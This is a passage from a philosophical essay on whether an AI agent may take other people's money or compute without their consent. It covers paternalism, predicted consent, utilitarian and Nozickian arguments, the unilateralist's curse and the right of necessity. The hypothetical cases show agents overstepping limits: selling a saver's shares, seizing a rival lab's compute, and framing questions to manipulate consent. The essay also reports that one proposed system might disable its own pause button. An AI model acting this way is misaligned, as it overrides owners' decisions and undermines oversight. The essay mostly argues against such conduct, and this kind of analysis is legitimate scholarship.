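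Shiffrin's account differs from Dworkin's definition because A need not be trying to benefit B. Suppose the saver gives £100 a month to a donkey sanctuary, and the agent redirects the gift to malaria nets because it thinks she has chosen badly. The agent isn't doing this for her welfare, but it has replaced her judgement about what to do with her money with its own. Shiffrin also doesn't require A to reduce B's options, so a saver who ends up richer, with more choices than before, can still object to how it happened.

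Conly replies to such objections that treating people according to their actual abilities is not disrespectful. On her view, if people are bad at weighing distant risks, a law that compensates for this does not insult them. Her reply seems even stronger when the paternalist is an AI agent with a record of investing better than the owner.

The answer depends on whether the wrong is an insult to the owner's abilities. Fox (2019) argues that the insult of paternalism is an acute lack of recognition respect for the person, which isn't unique to paternalism. He thinks paternalism still has a special significance, partly because it intrudes on areas that independent agents typically control. This intrusion explains the savings case better, because someone can admit that her accountant is better with money than she is and still be angry that he sold her shares.

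Shiffrin's account presupposes some view of what an owner may legitimately control. Someone who thinks that large fortunes belong partly to the public will draw that boundary differently, and the idea of substituted judgement doesn't show where to draw it. Few people would dispute that an owner may decide what to do with a modest savings account.

### Approval that comes later

If taking the resources is wrong because the owner didn't decide, perhaps something else can substitute for her decision. In his 1972 article, Gerald Dworkin suggests that a parent who restricts a child makes a kind of wager that the child will later recognise the restriction as wise. He calls this future-oriented consent. An agent could make the same wager about the saver, expecting her to be pleased when she reads next year's statement.

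Relying on later approval is reasonable with small children, because they can't yet give meaningful consent and the parent has to do something in the meantime. A competent saver, however, can consent now. Her later approval will also depend heavily on luck. If the market falls, she will be furious about a trade that was sensible when the agent made it, and if the market rises, she may forgive a reckless one. Whether the agent was entitled to make the trade can't depend on how the market moves afterwards.

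An agent may also be able to influence the owner into approving afterward, by choosing when to tell her, which comparison to show her and how to describe what it did. The more persuasive the agent is, the weaker her approval is as evidence that the taking was good for her. The agent also has to act before it knows how she will react, so it can rely only on a prediction of her approval, which makes later consent a form of predicted consent.

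### Consent she would have given

Hypothetical consent is the agreement an agent would have given if asked under stated conditions. Philosophers have used it to justify whole political systems, and Gerald Dworkin describes a similar defence of paternalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On this defence, because we know that we give too little weight to future benefits, we might all agree, given suitable knowledge and motivation, to a law that makes us wear seat belts. Savers might well agree to compulsory pensions for the same reason. They would be much less likely to agree to let any sufficiently capable agent that obtained their passwords trade for them.

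Ronald Dworkin, a legal philosopher not to be confused with Gerald Dworkin, wrote in 1973 that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, he owns a painting and would have accepted $100 for it on Monday, when he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would plainly be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed to on Monday.

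Dworkin accepted that hypothetical agreements can draw attention to other reasons. If poker players discover halfway through a hand that the deck is a card short, one of them may argue for throwing the hand in by saying that they would all have agreed to it beforehand. The underlying reason is that throwing it in is fair, which the player could say without mentioning an agreement. Fox (2014), in *Party to the Hypothetical Contract*, reports that social contract theorists have since mostly used hypothetical consent to justify principles and have avoided the question of how it could bind anyone.

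On this view, hypothetical consent adds nothing of its own, but David Enoch disagrees in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He separates two concerns that people conflate as autonomy. Sovereignty is having the last word over some matter, and non-alienation is a fit between what happens to someone and her deep commitments. Hypothetical consent can matter for non-alienation even though it can't give her the last word.

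Suppose doctors can save an unconscious patient with a blood transfusion that her religion forbids. She can't make the decision, so she can't exercise sovereignty over it. But what she would have said still matters, even if the doctors are sure that her religion is false and that the transfusion is good for her. Her hypothetical refusal is therefore more than evidence about what is best.

Enoch's distinction between non-alienation and sovereignty seems right, but it does little to justify what the agent did. If the saver would have agreed to the new investment, she isn't alienated from the result. She was awake and reachable, though, so her sovereignty was also at stake, and the agent bypassed it by not asking her.

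### Predicting a patient's answer

Doctors have had to take predicted consent seriously because many patients can't decide for themselves. Under the usual standard, substituted judgement, a relative or other proxy has to choose what the patient would have chosen. Proxies are not very good at this. In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies that put hypothetical scenarios to patients and their proxies separately, and found that the proxies predicted the patients' answers correctly 68% of the time.

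Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to do better than the proxies. Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in which conditions, record facts such as age, sex and religion, and use the correlations to estimate what a particular incapacitated patient would want. Early evidence suggested that this might not be hard. In 2007 Shalowitz and his colleagues tried predicting that patients want treatment whenever it offers at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. This rule did about as well as the proxies. All these figures come from people imagining an illness, so they don't measure how well anyone could predict what patients would choose when actually ill.

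Some critics objected to the kind of evidence the predictor would use. Nathaniel Sharadin compared using it to convicting a defendant on bare statistics about a group he belongs to. Even if 80% of women of a patient's age and religion would refuse a ventilator, the figure isn't based on her own reasons for wanting or refusing one.

Brian Earp and colleagues answered this in 2024 by proposing a personalised predictor. Developers would fine-tune a language model on a patient's own writing, such as emails and social media posts, and on any records of her past medical choices. They argued that the proposal was technically feasible and ethically desirable, but did not report an accuracy for it.

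Marco Annoni replied that the tool doesn't respect the patient's autonomy in the way its defenders suppose. Giving her the treatment she would have preferred isn't the same as respecting her autonomy, and she can't exercise autonomy through a model once she has lost the capacity to decide. He thought such tools might still be worth having because they could honour the patient's identity or ease the burden on her relatives. In Enoch's terms, a good predictor serves the patient's non-alienation but doesn't restore her sovereignty.

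Most people don't discuss ventilators in their emails, so a language model trained on a patient's emails may have little evidence of whether she would refuse one. It can still write a fluent refusal that sounds exactly like her, and her relatives might find that hard to discount. Savers leave much better records, because past trades are real decisions about money.

### If the prediction were perfect

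If an agent could predict with certainty that the saver would say yes, it would not need to ask her in order to learn what she wants. Asking would be a formality if there were no other reason to do it.

But consent also changes what others may do. The owner has the power to permit a transfer, and predicting that she would permit it does not give anyone permission. Even if a lawyer knows exactly how a judge will rule, the lawyer's client can't start knocking down a disputed wall until the judge has ruled. Likewise, only the saver may move her money unless she lets someone else do it.

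People take milk from a friend's fridge without asking because they know she would say yes. This is usually acceptable because the friends have built an understanding over years of taking each other's milk. That understanding is close to actual consent given in general terms, so the case is at most a weak counterexample to requiring consent. A stranger who had studied her habits and was just as sure she would say yes should still ask. Likewise, an agent can't create such an understanding by studying a saver, though she can create one by giving it a mandate.

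Whether an owner would consent can also depend on how the request is worded. Gerald Dworkin mentions the finding that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. If a saver would say yes to one accurate description of a trade and no to another, there is no single answer for the agent to predict. An agent that could predict her response to every wording could search for one that gets a yes. Its prediction would be correct, but it would reflect the agent's choice of words at least as much as her wishes. Wording can also affect her answer when the agent actually asks her, but then she can ask questions or take time to decide.

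Knowing that the owner would say yes still makes taking without asking less wrong, because she can't complain that the agent did something she would have hated. What remains may be a small wrong, and perhaps a very small one if the trade is trivial and easy to undo. But the agent also knows that she wouldn't refuse if asked, so when it can reach her in a few seconds, it has almost no reason not to ask.

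A predicted refusal matters more than predicted agreement. An agent that treats the owner's likely agreement as a reason to take her money must also treat her likely refusal as a reason not to. It may not take the money before she has a chance to object, because not asking her for fear of a "no" is a way of overriding that "no". If the agent thinks she would refuse only because she has the facts wrong, it can tell her the facts. If she would refuse even when fully informed, taking the money is hard paternalism, and a more accurate prediction of her refusal makes it harder to justify.

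The agent may still ask the owner, even if it expects her to refuse. People sometimes surprise those who know them best, and if the agent withholds a good offer because it thinks she would turn it down, it is also deciding for her.

### Gold for people who cannot be asked

Shiffrin gives an example in which asking is impossible. It comes from "Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm" (1999), a paper on whether parents can wrong children by creating them. A rich man wants to share his wealth with the people of a neighbouring island, who are already comfortably off. He can't visit or communicate with them, so he flies over and drops cubes of gold, each worth $5 million. He tries not to hit anyone but knows he might, and one cube breaks a man's arm.

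The injured man, whom Shiffrin calls Unlucky, admits he is better off overall with the gold and the broken arm than with neither. He isn't sure he would have agreed to the risk beforehand. Shiffrin thinks the donor wronged him and owes him an apology and compensation for the arm, even though the gold is worth $5 million.

Shiffrin contrasts this with a rescuer who has to break an unconscious person's arm to save her from something worse. The rescuer acts permissibly if nothing suggests that the person would object. Neither Unlucky nor the rescued person consented, and Unlucky may have gained more on balance. According to Shiffrin, the cases differ because the rescuer prevents a greater harm, whereas the donor confers a pure benefit, a good that doesn't remove or prevent any harm. In her view, one may impose a lesser harm without consent to avert a greater one, but not to provide a pure benefit.

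An agent might describe every benefit as a harm averted, for example by telling a saver that it had rescued her from a 3% return. Shiffrin reserves "harm" for conditions such as pain, disability and death, which cut a person off from the life she wills, so being worse off than one might have been isn't enough. A comfortable saver who misses a better return isn't harmed in this sense, but one who can't heat her house in old age might be.

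Some people will find this distinction too sharp. If the cube had only scratched Unlucky's hand, $5 million would seem to make up for it, but a strict ban on imposing any harm for the sake of pure benefits would still forbid dropping the cube. The distinction is more plausible as a large difference in weight than as an absolute rule.

Even so, it divides the savings case in two. If the agent moves money out of a sound fund for a better return, it resembles the donor, but its act is harder to justify than his because it could have asked the owner. If the fund is about to collapse while the owner is on a plane, the agent resembles the rescuer. Whether emergencies permit such acts is a separate question, but paternalism is most likely to be justified when the owner faces serious harm and can't be reached.

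### Conditions for an AI system that helps

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) sets out when an AI system benefits people without wronging them. It builds on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they can do and be, not just by what they own. A person's resources, abilities and society together determine which lives are open to her.

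They give two necessary conditions for a permissible interaction. First, it must leave her with at least one available life in which she stays above a minimum on every basic capability, such as bodily health and control over her environment. Second, it must respect her own values, which they represent as a list of scores *v*, one for each of her life goals, without adding them into a single number. A life is maximal if no other available life scores at least as well on every goal and better on one. After the interaction, for every life *b* that was maximal before, her new set Q′ must contain some life *b*′ that is at least as good on every goal:

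*v*(*b*′) ≥ *v*(*b*)

Suppose the saver cares about income and about standing by her family's firm, and we score each out of ten. Staying in the firm gives (3, 9), and the agent's investment gives (8, 2). Neither beats the other on both counts, so both are maximal. If the agent sells her shares and she can't buy them back, she has lost (3, 9) and has nothing to replace it, which breaks the second condition. In this model, no amount of income can make up for a loss of loyalty.

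If she could reverse the sale at no cost, Q′ would still contain (3, 9) and the agent would pass. But passing doesn't make the sale permissible, since the conditions are only necessary. London and Heidari also require anyone who acts paternalistically to meet four further conditions. They illustrate these with a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards the wrong underground train, and a friend who pulls him off:

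- The friend knows what he would choose if he made an informed and considered choice by his own values.
- He is ignorant of some fact that would lead him to choose differently.
- It isn't possible in the circumstances to tell him.
- The means are proportionate, so the friend may not injure him or stop the whole train.

The agent in the savings case fails the third condition if it could have sent a message, and it also fails the second if she is staying because of loyalty. London and Heidari expect justified paternalism to be rare, partly because anyone's estimate of another person's values is likely to be inaccurate.

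They are more optimistic about limits that people set for themselves. Someone who knows she is vulnerable to scams could install a system that cuts off fraudulent calls or stops her from buying gift cards after such a call. Similarly, the saver who never fills in the form could authorise the agent, in a calm moment, to act for her if she later fails to, within limits she has chosen.

London and Heidari also warn against domination, in which one party controls another's information or circumstances enough to get whatever choice it wants from her, regardless of her values. An agent that knew how the saver would respond to every wording of a question would already have much of this power, even if it never touched her account without permission.

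Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI system that would increase people's power to achieve many possible goals without forming any belief about which goals they have. They think people's preferences change too much, and are too poorly revealed, for an AI system to rely on its estimates of them. They also object that London and Heidari's approach requires a deep understanding of meaning and a list of basic capabilities that is difficult to compile.

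To measure a person's power, the system estimates the probability *V* that she could reach each possible goal *g* if she pursued it. In the version they tested, it squares these probabilities, adds them and takes the logarithm:

*W* = log₂ Σ *V*(*g*)²

Someone who can reach any of eight goals for certain has three bits of power. Squaring the probabilities gives more weight to reliable options, so two certain options count for more than four that each work half the time. The estimates allow for human error, so the system has a reason to avoid overwhelming people with choices and to check before carrying out an irreversible command. In a simple model where people give the wrong command 10% of the time, it asks for confirmation twice before obeying.

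Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small simulated grid where a locked door blocked a person from her goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way, although it never knew where she wanted to go. This shows that a system can help someone without guessing her goal. But nobody in the grid owned the key or had any reason to refuse help, so the experiment didn't test taking something from its owner.

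A system can increase an owner's power without giving her a right to refuse. Moving the saver's money to a better investment could easily raise *W*, since a richer person can reach more goals, and the formula doesn't require her agreement. When several people are involved, the system adds up their power in a way that favours those who have little. If it took away someone's last choice between two options, no gain to one other person who already had at least that much choice could make up for the loss, though gains to several people together could. It may also take one option from a person who has many if another person in the same position gains two. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their system might redistribute power between people, give them false beliefs about one another, or disable its own pause button if it considered itself very helpful. They are unsure whether these effects would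 be undesirable, since the system would cause them only when doing so increased people's power overall, but an owner who lost options to somebody else would have an obvious reason to think they were.

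## Taking from one agent to benefit others

In the laboratory case, an agent takes a rival's compute for medical research and claims that patients will gain more than the rival loses. Suppose the rival's project would have given the people behind it 40 units of welfare, a measure of how well their lives go, and the medical research will give patients 90. Taking the compute raises total welfare by 50, but the people behind the rival's project lose 40.

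Act-utilitarians hold that the right act is the available one that produces the most total welfare, counting everyone's equally. If the agent can only take the compute or leave it, they conclude that the agent should take it. The total already includes the rival's 40 units, so the rival can't complain that the agent ignored its loss.

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), Peter Singer defended a similar principle about giving: if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. David Schmidtz (2024), in *Toward Moral Science*, takes this to mean that if anyone in the world has a better use for the dollar in your pocket, you must send it to them. Singer was addressing the person with the dollar. But if only total welfare matters, it makes no basic difference whether the holder sends the dollar or someone else takes it, because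 it does the same good either way.

The argument doesn't require the AI agent taking the compute to have any welfare, since the patients are the ones who benefit. The agent only needs to be right about what others gain and lose. Whether the holder has welfare matters more. If the rival is an AI agent that holds the compute in trust, the 40 units belong to the people it acts for. If the rival owned the compute but had no welfare, a utilitarian would count its loss as zero, and its right to refuse would need some other basis.

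### If the estimate is wrong

Suppose the research gives patients 90 units if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Taking the compute then raises expected welfare only if the chance of success is above 40/90, or about 44%.

The patients' gain and the rival's loss are also hard to put on one scale. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that in standard utility theory, multiplying all of an agent's utilities by a positive constant changes none of its choices. The taker therefore can't learn from the rival's behaviour whether its loss is 40 or 120 on the patients' scale. It has to use other evidence, such as how much people suffer. That evidence may be good enough when patients are dying and the rival is rendering advertisements, but not when two laboratories are working on different diseases.

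Even an agent with unbiased estimates will tend to take too often. If it considers many possible takings and acts on those that look best, it will disproportionately choose ones it has overestimated. It should therefore adjust each estimate towards the average for similar projects. Suppose similar projects are worth 20 units on average, and the agent's past errors are large enough that its own estimate of 90 units should get only a quarter of the weight. Its best guess is then 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 20 = 37.5 units, which is less than the rival would lose.

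A more capable agent makes smaller errors and can make this correction itself, which reduces the problem. The reduction is smaller when the agent assesses the rival's project, because much of the information it needs may be in files it has never seen.

### Many agents with the same idea

Even after an agent has corrected its own estimate, other agents may be able to take the same compute. If each acts on its own judgement, the most optimistic one decides for all of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It arises in their model even though every agent wants only the common good and is as likely to guess too low as too high.

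In the model, an initiative has a true value *V*, and each of *N* agents estimates it with an independent random error. An agent goes ahead if its estimate is positive. If *V* is negative, the chance that at least one agent wrongly goes ahead is

*P* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

where *F*(*x*) is the chance that an error is smaller than *x*. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution, and taking the compute would do harm equal to one standard deviation of those errors, so *V* = −1. One agent acting alone would take it 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that somebody takes it is about 50%, and with ten it is 82%.

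A sufficiently rational agent can correct for this without talking to the others. It considers what the initiative is probably worth given that no other agent wants to go ahead, and acts only if its own estimate exceeds a higher threshold. If the true values of initiatives average zero and vary as much as the agents' errors in estimating them, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 standard deviations for two agents and 1 for four. But to set the threshold, the agent has to know roughly how many others could have taken the compute and didn't, and there may be no record of them.

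Bostrom and colleagues suggest simpler remedies, including holding a vote and deferring to laws or customs that already limit unilateral action. They also show that letting only the tallest agent decide would remove the group's bias towards acting, although nobody would adopt such a rule. Ownership similarly lets one agent decide, but it chooses the holder, who usually knows more about its own compute than the tallest agent would. The comparison is imperfect because the holder may care more about its own interests than about the common good.

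When any one agent can block a project, each additional agent makes it more likely that a good project will be blocked by mistake. If a worthwhile study needs compute from five laboratories, any one of them can stop it by underestimating its value. A right to refuse therefore reduces wrongful takings but also lets agents block some worthwhile projects.

The model also assumes that agents make errors independently, which may not be true of AI agents. Copies of one AI system would tend to make the same mistake, so adding more copies would raise the risk by less than the formula predicts. But their agreement would also be poor evidence that taking the resources was a good idea.

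Bostrom and colleagues admit that history doesn't clearly support their advice. For example, most people with access to the Pentagon Papers presumably thought Daniel Ellsberg shouldn't leak them, but he did, and they revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, treats this admission as a serious weakness. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better, and that the unilateralist's curse may have done good only by offsetting excessive deference to authority. Whoever is right, dissenters mostly need the freedom to speak and to use their own resources in order to benefit others. A laboratory with an unpopular theory, for example, can test it on its own machines.

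### When others respond

The calculation so far assumes that no one else changes their behavior in response to the taking. Suppose a hundred other laboratories hear about it, and each loses one unit of welfare by locking down its machines. Total welfare then falls by 100, which turns the gain of 50 into a loss of 50. The agent would also need to count any work that laboratories abandon because they no longer expect to keep the results.

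Schmidtz (2016) argues in *After Solipsism* that much utilitarian reasoning goes wrong by leaving out how others will respond. He distinguishes parametric games such as solitaire, which have a single player, from strategic games such as poker, where other players also make decisions. Adam Smith mocked the "man of system" who arranges people like chess pieces and forgets that each has "a principle of motion of its own". In a strategic game, an agent chooses only its own move, and the outcome depends on everyone's. An agent can choose to take another agent's compute, but it can't choose that everyone else carries on as before, even if that outcome would be best.

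This is why Schmidtz thinks unconditional sacrifice is a poor ideal. If others can rely on you to give whatever they do, they benefit from contributing nothing. You do more good by giving them an incentive to cooperate. Similarly, he argues that hospitals save lives partly because patients trust them. If a hospital killed one patient whenever the organs would save five others, most patients would soon stay away.

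An act-utilitarian can reply that other people's responses are also consequences, so the agent should include them in its calculation. That is correct, and an agent that counted the hundred laboratories' responses would leave the compute alone. The remaining dispute is whether the agent should calculate afresh each time or follow a rule. Patients wouldn't be much reassured by a surgeon who spared them only because she had calculated that morning that it was for the best, since they want to know that she doesn't make that calculation at all. A rule consequentialist therefore judges rules by how well things go when people generally accept them, and then judges acts by those rules. A rule against taking compute without consent could do better than case-by-case calculation even if some of the takings it forbids would have helped.

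Even if an agent takes resources secretly, people may still guard against it, because they respond to what they expect an agent to do as well as to what they discover. If thousands of copies of the agent are running with the same dispositions, one discovered theft is evidence about all of them. The agent would need to be confident that no copy will ever be caught, and the gain from taking one laboratory's compute is small compared with the harm if it is wrong.

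Schmidtz's evidence for rules is mostly historical. He cites Amartya Sen's finding that market democracies haven't had famines, which Schmidtz attributes partly to farmers being free to grow food and sell it where prices are good. He calls history "a complex, poorly controlled experiment", and it contains no cases of agents vastly more capable than everyone around them. An agent that could predict every response would need rules less. If it were also too strong to guard against, others might not waste effort trying. Schmidtz also accepts that some situations have only one player. He thinks someone who walks past a drowning child should wade in, because there's nobody to teach to cooperate and the situation probably won't recur.

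### The separateness of persons

These objections leave open the possibility that a taking raises total welfare, but Robert Nozick thought it could be wrong even then. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known defence of libertarianism, he argues that imposing losses on some people so that others gain more is different from a person accepting a loss for their own larger benefit. Someone who goes to the dentist now to avoid toothache later gets the benefit themselves, while society is not a further person who gets anything. If an agent takes the rival's compute, the rival's people are 40 units worse off and the patients are 90 better off, but nobody receives the net gain of 50.

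The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* argues that this reasoning is too hasty. Without believing in a social entity, a utilitarian can hold that it is rational to produce as much net benefit as possible, whoever receives it. She can treat the dentist as a special case in which the same person bears the cost and gets the benefit. To answer her, Nozick has to insist that benefits can offset costs only within a single life. Even if he is right, he has shown only that the patients' gain doesn't justify the rival's loss, not that imposing the loss wrongs the rival. He thinks it does, because it treats people with ends of their own as means to other people's ends. The entry treats this argument as suggestive but not compelling.

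Nozick concludes that rights are side constraints, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of protecting rights. On his view, a person may not kill one innocent person even to stop someone else from killing three. Likewise, an agent may not seize one laboratory's compute to prevent three other seizures. He leaves open whether constraints hold when respecting them would lead to catastrophe. In one chapter he also allows some infringements of rights if the taker compensates the victim, but curing patients with a rival laboratory's compute would not compensate that laboratory.

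A rule consequentialist may agree with Nozick that the agent should leave the compute alone, but she would have to change her mind if reliable evidence showed that a rule permitting such takings worked better. Nozick wouldn't change his, and that is the main attraction of his view for anyone who expects to be the less capable party. It is also the main drawback, because the patients are separate persons too and their lives may depend on the research.

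His objection hardly applies to the ordinary sub-agent case. If two sub-agents have no interests of their own and work for the same principal, then when compute is moved from one to the other, the principal bears the loss for their own benefit, like someone who goes to the dentist. The objection does apply if the sub-agents work for different principals.

### Why taxation is different

Governments take resources without each owner's consent, and most people accept this. An agent that takes resources from a rich laboratory to help sick people might therefore describe this as a small private tax.

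A tax on a hundred laboratories could raise the same 40 units by taking 0.4 from each, so no laboratory loses its whole project. As with a compulsory pension, the rule is public and voters can repeal it. Laboratories can also plan for the tax and challenge their assessments in court, and the people who set the rate usually pay it too. The agent, by contrast, acts in secret, chooses one laboratory and decides for itself what the compute is worth. A tax also requires a collective decision, whereas a private taking requires only one capable agent that is optimistic enough. Taxpayers try to avoid taxes, but the legislature can observe the avoidance and adjust the rate.

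Nozick denies that these differences make taxation legitimate. The Fraser Institute's *Liberal and Socialist Conceptions of Distributive Justice* (2023) explains his claim that taxing earnings from labour is "on a par with forced labor". He argues that taking what someone earns in five hours is like making her work five hours for someone else. He compares a man who works overtime to buy things with one who prefers free time. He asks how the state may take the first man's extra earnings for the needy if it may not force the second man to work for them.

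Nozick makes the same point about voting in *The Tale of the Slave* (1974), a story in nine steps that begins with a slave at the mercy of a brutal master. The master gradually becomes kinder. In one step, according to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he stops demanding three days' work a week and instead demands three-sevenths of the slave's wages. Later, ten thousand others vote on what happens to the slave. In the last step, they add the slave's vote to theirs, though it matters only if they are exactly tied. Nozick then asks which step made it no longer the tale of a slave.

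The story shows that having a vote doesn't by itself protect someone from the majority. But the last step need not be slavery just because no single step ended it, in the same way that grains of sand can become a heap even though no single grain makes them one. Nozick's argument about earnings also depends on how complete a person's ownership is. In *Taxation, Redistribution and Property Rights*, Vallentyne (2012) agrees that full moral ownership of a resource rules out just taxation of it, but finds that several forms of nearly full ownership do not. Richard Salsman reports in the *Independent Review* that Nozick later amended his view and endorsed inheritance taxes.

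This dispute over taxation does little to justify the agent's taking. If Nozick is right, the taking is wrong for the same reason taxation is. If his critics are right because taxes follow public rules that people can contest, their defense doesn't cover the agent, whose taking follows no such rules. The comparison helps the agent only if good results alone justify a tax, and even then the agent must show that its secret, unpredictable taking has results as good.

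Even public institutions usually leave this kind of decision to particular bodies. Schmidtz discusses *Armory v. Delamirie* (1722), in which a chimney sweep took a ring he had found to a jeweller, who kept it. The jeweller argued that the boy wasn't the ring's rightful owner. The judge set this aside because the court had to decide only whether the jeweller had wrongly taken the ring from the boy. Schmidtz adds that the judge would also have been wrong to make the parties contribute to famine relief, however good the cause. As with the ring, an agent that takes compute from an AI system can't excuse itself merely by showing that the system doesn't own it.

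### Beings that gain more from resources

Suppose that in the laboratory case the 90 units went to the agent itself rather than to strangers. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more welfare from whatever people give it than they lose. If only total welfare matters, everyone should keep giving it resources until they have nothing left. Nozick took this as a refutation of utilitarianism.

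Shulman and Bostrom think that there may one day be super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. They describe many ways in which a digital mind could become one. For instance, it might need little energy to run. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life. A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a person, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. Its designers might give it more intense pleasures than people evolved to feel.

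An agent's claim to more resources depends on how much welfare it would gain from them, not on how good it is at forecasting or planning. A trading program with no welfare doesn't benefit from money, however much it makes. Shulman and Bostrom assume that AI systems with a suitable design could be conscious, although they note that some philosophers don't consider consciousness necessary for moral status. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, an AI agent might need only preferences to have welfare. But preferences that are easy to satisfy give an agent only a weak claim to more resources. In one of their examples, a mind wants there to be at least fourteen stars. It already has what it wants, so taking another agent's compute wouldn't increase its welfare.

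Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian would have to transfer everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity die out once people were no longer useful to them. They note that many other theories forbid redistributing other people's possessions in this way. But forbidding it doesn't solve the problem. If a state paid the same basic income to every person and every digital mind, and digital minds multiplied quickly, the payment could fall below what a person needs to live, even though nobody had taken anything from its owner.

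*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one being that gains enormously with many beings that each gain a normal amount. The difference matters because many people who would sacrifice one life to save a million would refuse to sacrifice a million lives for one ecstatic machine. An agent may also have created the need it wants others to meet, for example by copying itself a thousand times and then claiming compute on behalf of the copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that societies could require anyone who creates digital minds to post a bond that covers the minds' needs, just as they might if people could make a baby every few minutes.

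"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" proposes a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. A total utilitarian would find this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Humans might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, if digital minds made the world vastly richer than it is now. At today's level of wealth, the same division would leave nearly everyone starving, so the proposal doesn't support an agent taking resources before the new wealth exists. The compromise is also meant to be reached by agreement, so it doesn't permit super-beneficiaries to take resources unilaterally.

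### Higher moral status

A being might have a stronger claim because its interests matter more, not because it gets more welfare. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a super-patient. They cite Shelly Kagan's view that moral status comes in degrees and that an interest carries more weight if it belongs to a being of higher status. Suppose the agent would gain 20 units of welfare from taking the rival's compute, and the rival's people would lose 40. Ordinary utilitarians would tell the agent not to take it. But if the agent's interests counted three times as much, its gain would count as 60 and outweigh the loss.

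Most of the dispute over whether such beings could exist concerns humans with radically enhanced minds. Allen Buchanan argued in "Moral Status and Human Enhancement" (2009) that moral status depends on a threshold. On his view, any being that can reason about what to do and answer for its reasons is a person, and having more of that ability doesn't give it a higher status. Buchanan's threshold resembles the competence threshold, but it determines how much someone's interests count rather than whether she may decide for herself.

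Jeff McMahan, in "Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement" (2009), explored a difficulty for such thresholds. If killing a person is worse than killing a mouse because people have greater mental capacities, beings whose capacities exceeded ours by as much might have even stronger protection against being killed. Nicholas Agar defended the possibility of such beings in 2013. We already recognise that persons have higher status than mice, and mice higher status than rocks, so he saw little reason to assume that the series ends with us. We can't describe what would come next, but he thought the limits of our minds made that unsurprising. He concluded that creating these beings would be wrong, because it might become permissible to sacrifice ordinary people for their sake.

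In "Human Enhancement and Supra-Personal Moral Status" (2013), Thomas Douglas argued that Buchanan hadn't answered this worry. He replied instead that even if ordinary humans became less immune to permissible harm, the overall distribution of immunity across all beings need not get worse. That may be a good answer to someone who wants to ban enhancement, but it does little to reassure the humans who lose some of their protection.

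An agent may be harder to justify sacrificing without having a greater claim to other people's resources. If an AI agent had the higher status McMahan discusses, shutting it down might be worse than killing a person, but it still might have no right to that person's savings. To justify taking them, the agent would need to show that it has interests, that its capacities give it a higher status, and that this status gives its interests extra weight when it competes for resources. None of this would matter in the laboratory case, because the agent is acting for patients who have the same status as the people its rival serves.

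People take honey from bees without asking, and they defend this partly by pointing to the bees' lower status. A being as far above people as people are above bees could offer the same defence for taking a person's compute. But unlike a bee, a person can understand the request and say no, so the being would have to explain why its higher status means her answer doesn't matter.

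## Emergency, compensation and the limits of refusal

Many people who would object to the taking in the savings case or the laboratory case would accept it in the emergency case, where an agent drains a delivery robot's battery to keep a patient's ventilator running. It is hard to justify taking the charge without also allowing the agent to take anything it can put to good use and pay for.

### The right of necessity

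Medieval scholars asked whether a starving person may take someone else's bread. Van Duffel writes in *The Right of Necessity*, a review of a 2016 book by Alejandra Mancilla, that theologians at first followed Augustine and held that it was better to starve than to sin. Some twelfth-century canon lawyers disagreed, reasoning that human law had created private property and that extreme need temporarily restores the earlier condition in which anyone could use what she needed. Scholars across the Christian world accepted some version of this right for nearly five centuries, but it lost support in the eighteenth century.

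Thomas Aquinas defended taking another's property out of urgent need in *Whether it is lawful to steal through stress of need?*, an article of his thirteenth-century *Summa Theologiae*. He argues that material things exist to meet human needs, and that human laws dividing them up can't cancel that purpose. Whatever the rich have beyond their needs is therefore due to the poor. But since there are many poor people and the same goods can't help them all, each owner decides whom to help with her own. A needy person may help himself only if his need is evident and urgent and he has no other remedy. He may then take what he needs openly or secretly, and this isn't theft, because his need makes the thing his. Aquinas adds that one may also take secretly for a neighbour in similar need, which would cover an agent acting for a patient.

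Aquinas's limit counts against the agent in the laboratory case. Many good causes could use the rival's compute, so on his view the rival should choose among them.

*Famine, Affluence, and Aquinas* (2023) defends calling such a taking "not theft" as the only way to reconcile a set of intuitive norms about what people may keep and take, though doing so may look like a trick for keeping the rule that theft is always wrong.

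The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius gives the right a different basis in *The General Rights of Things*, a chapter of *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625). He supposes that the people who introduced private property wanted to depart as little as possible from natural equity, so they must have meant to allow an exception for extreme necessity. For this reason, he argues, passengers must share their food when a ship's provisions run low, and people may pull down a house to stop a fire from spreading.

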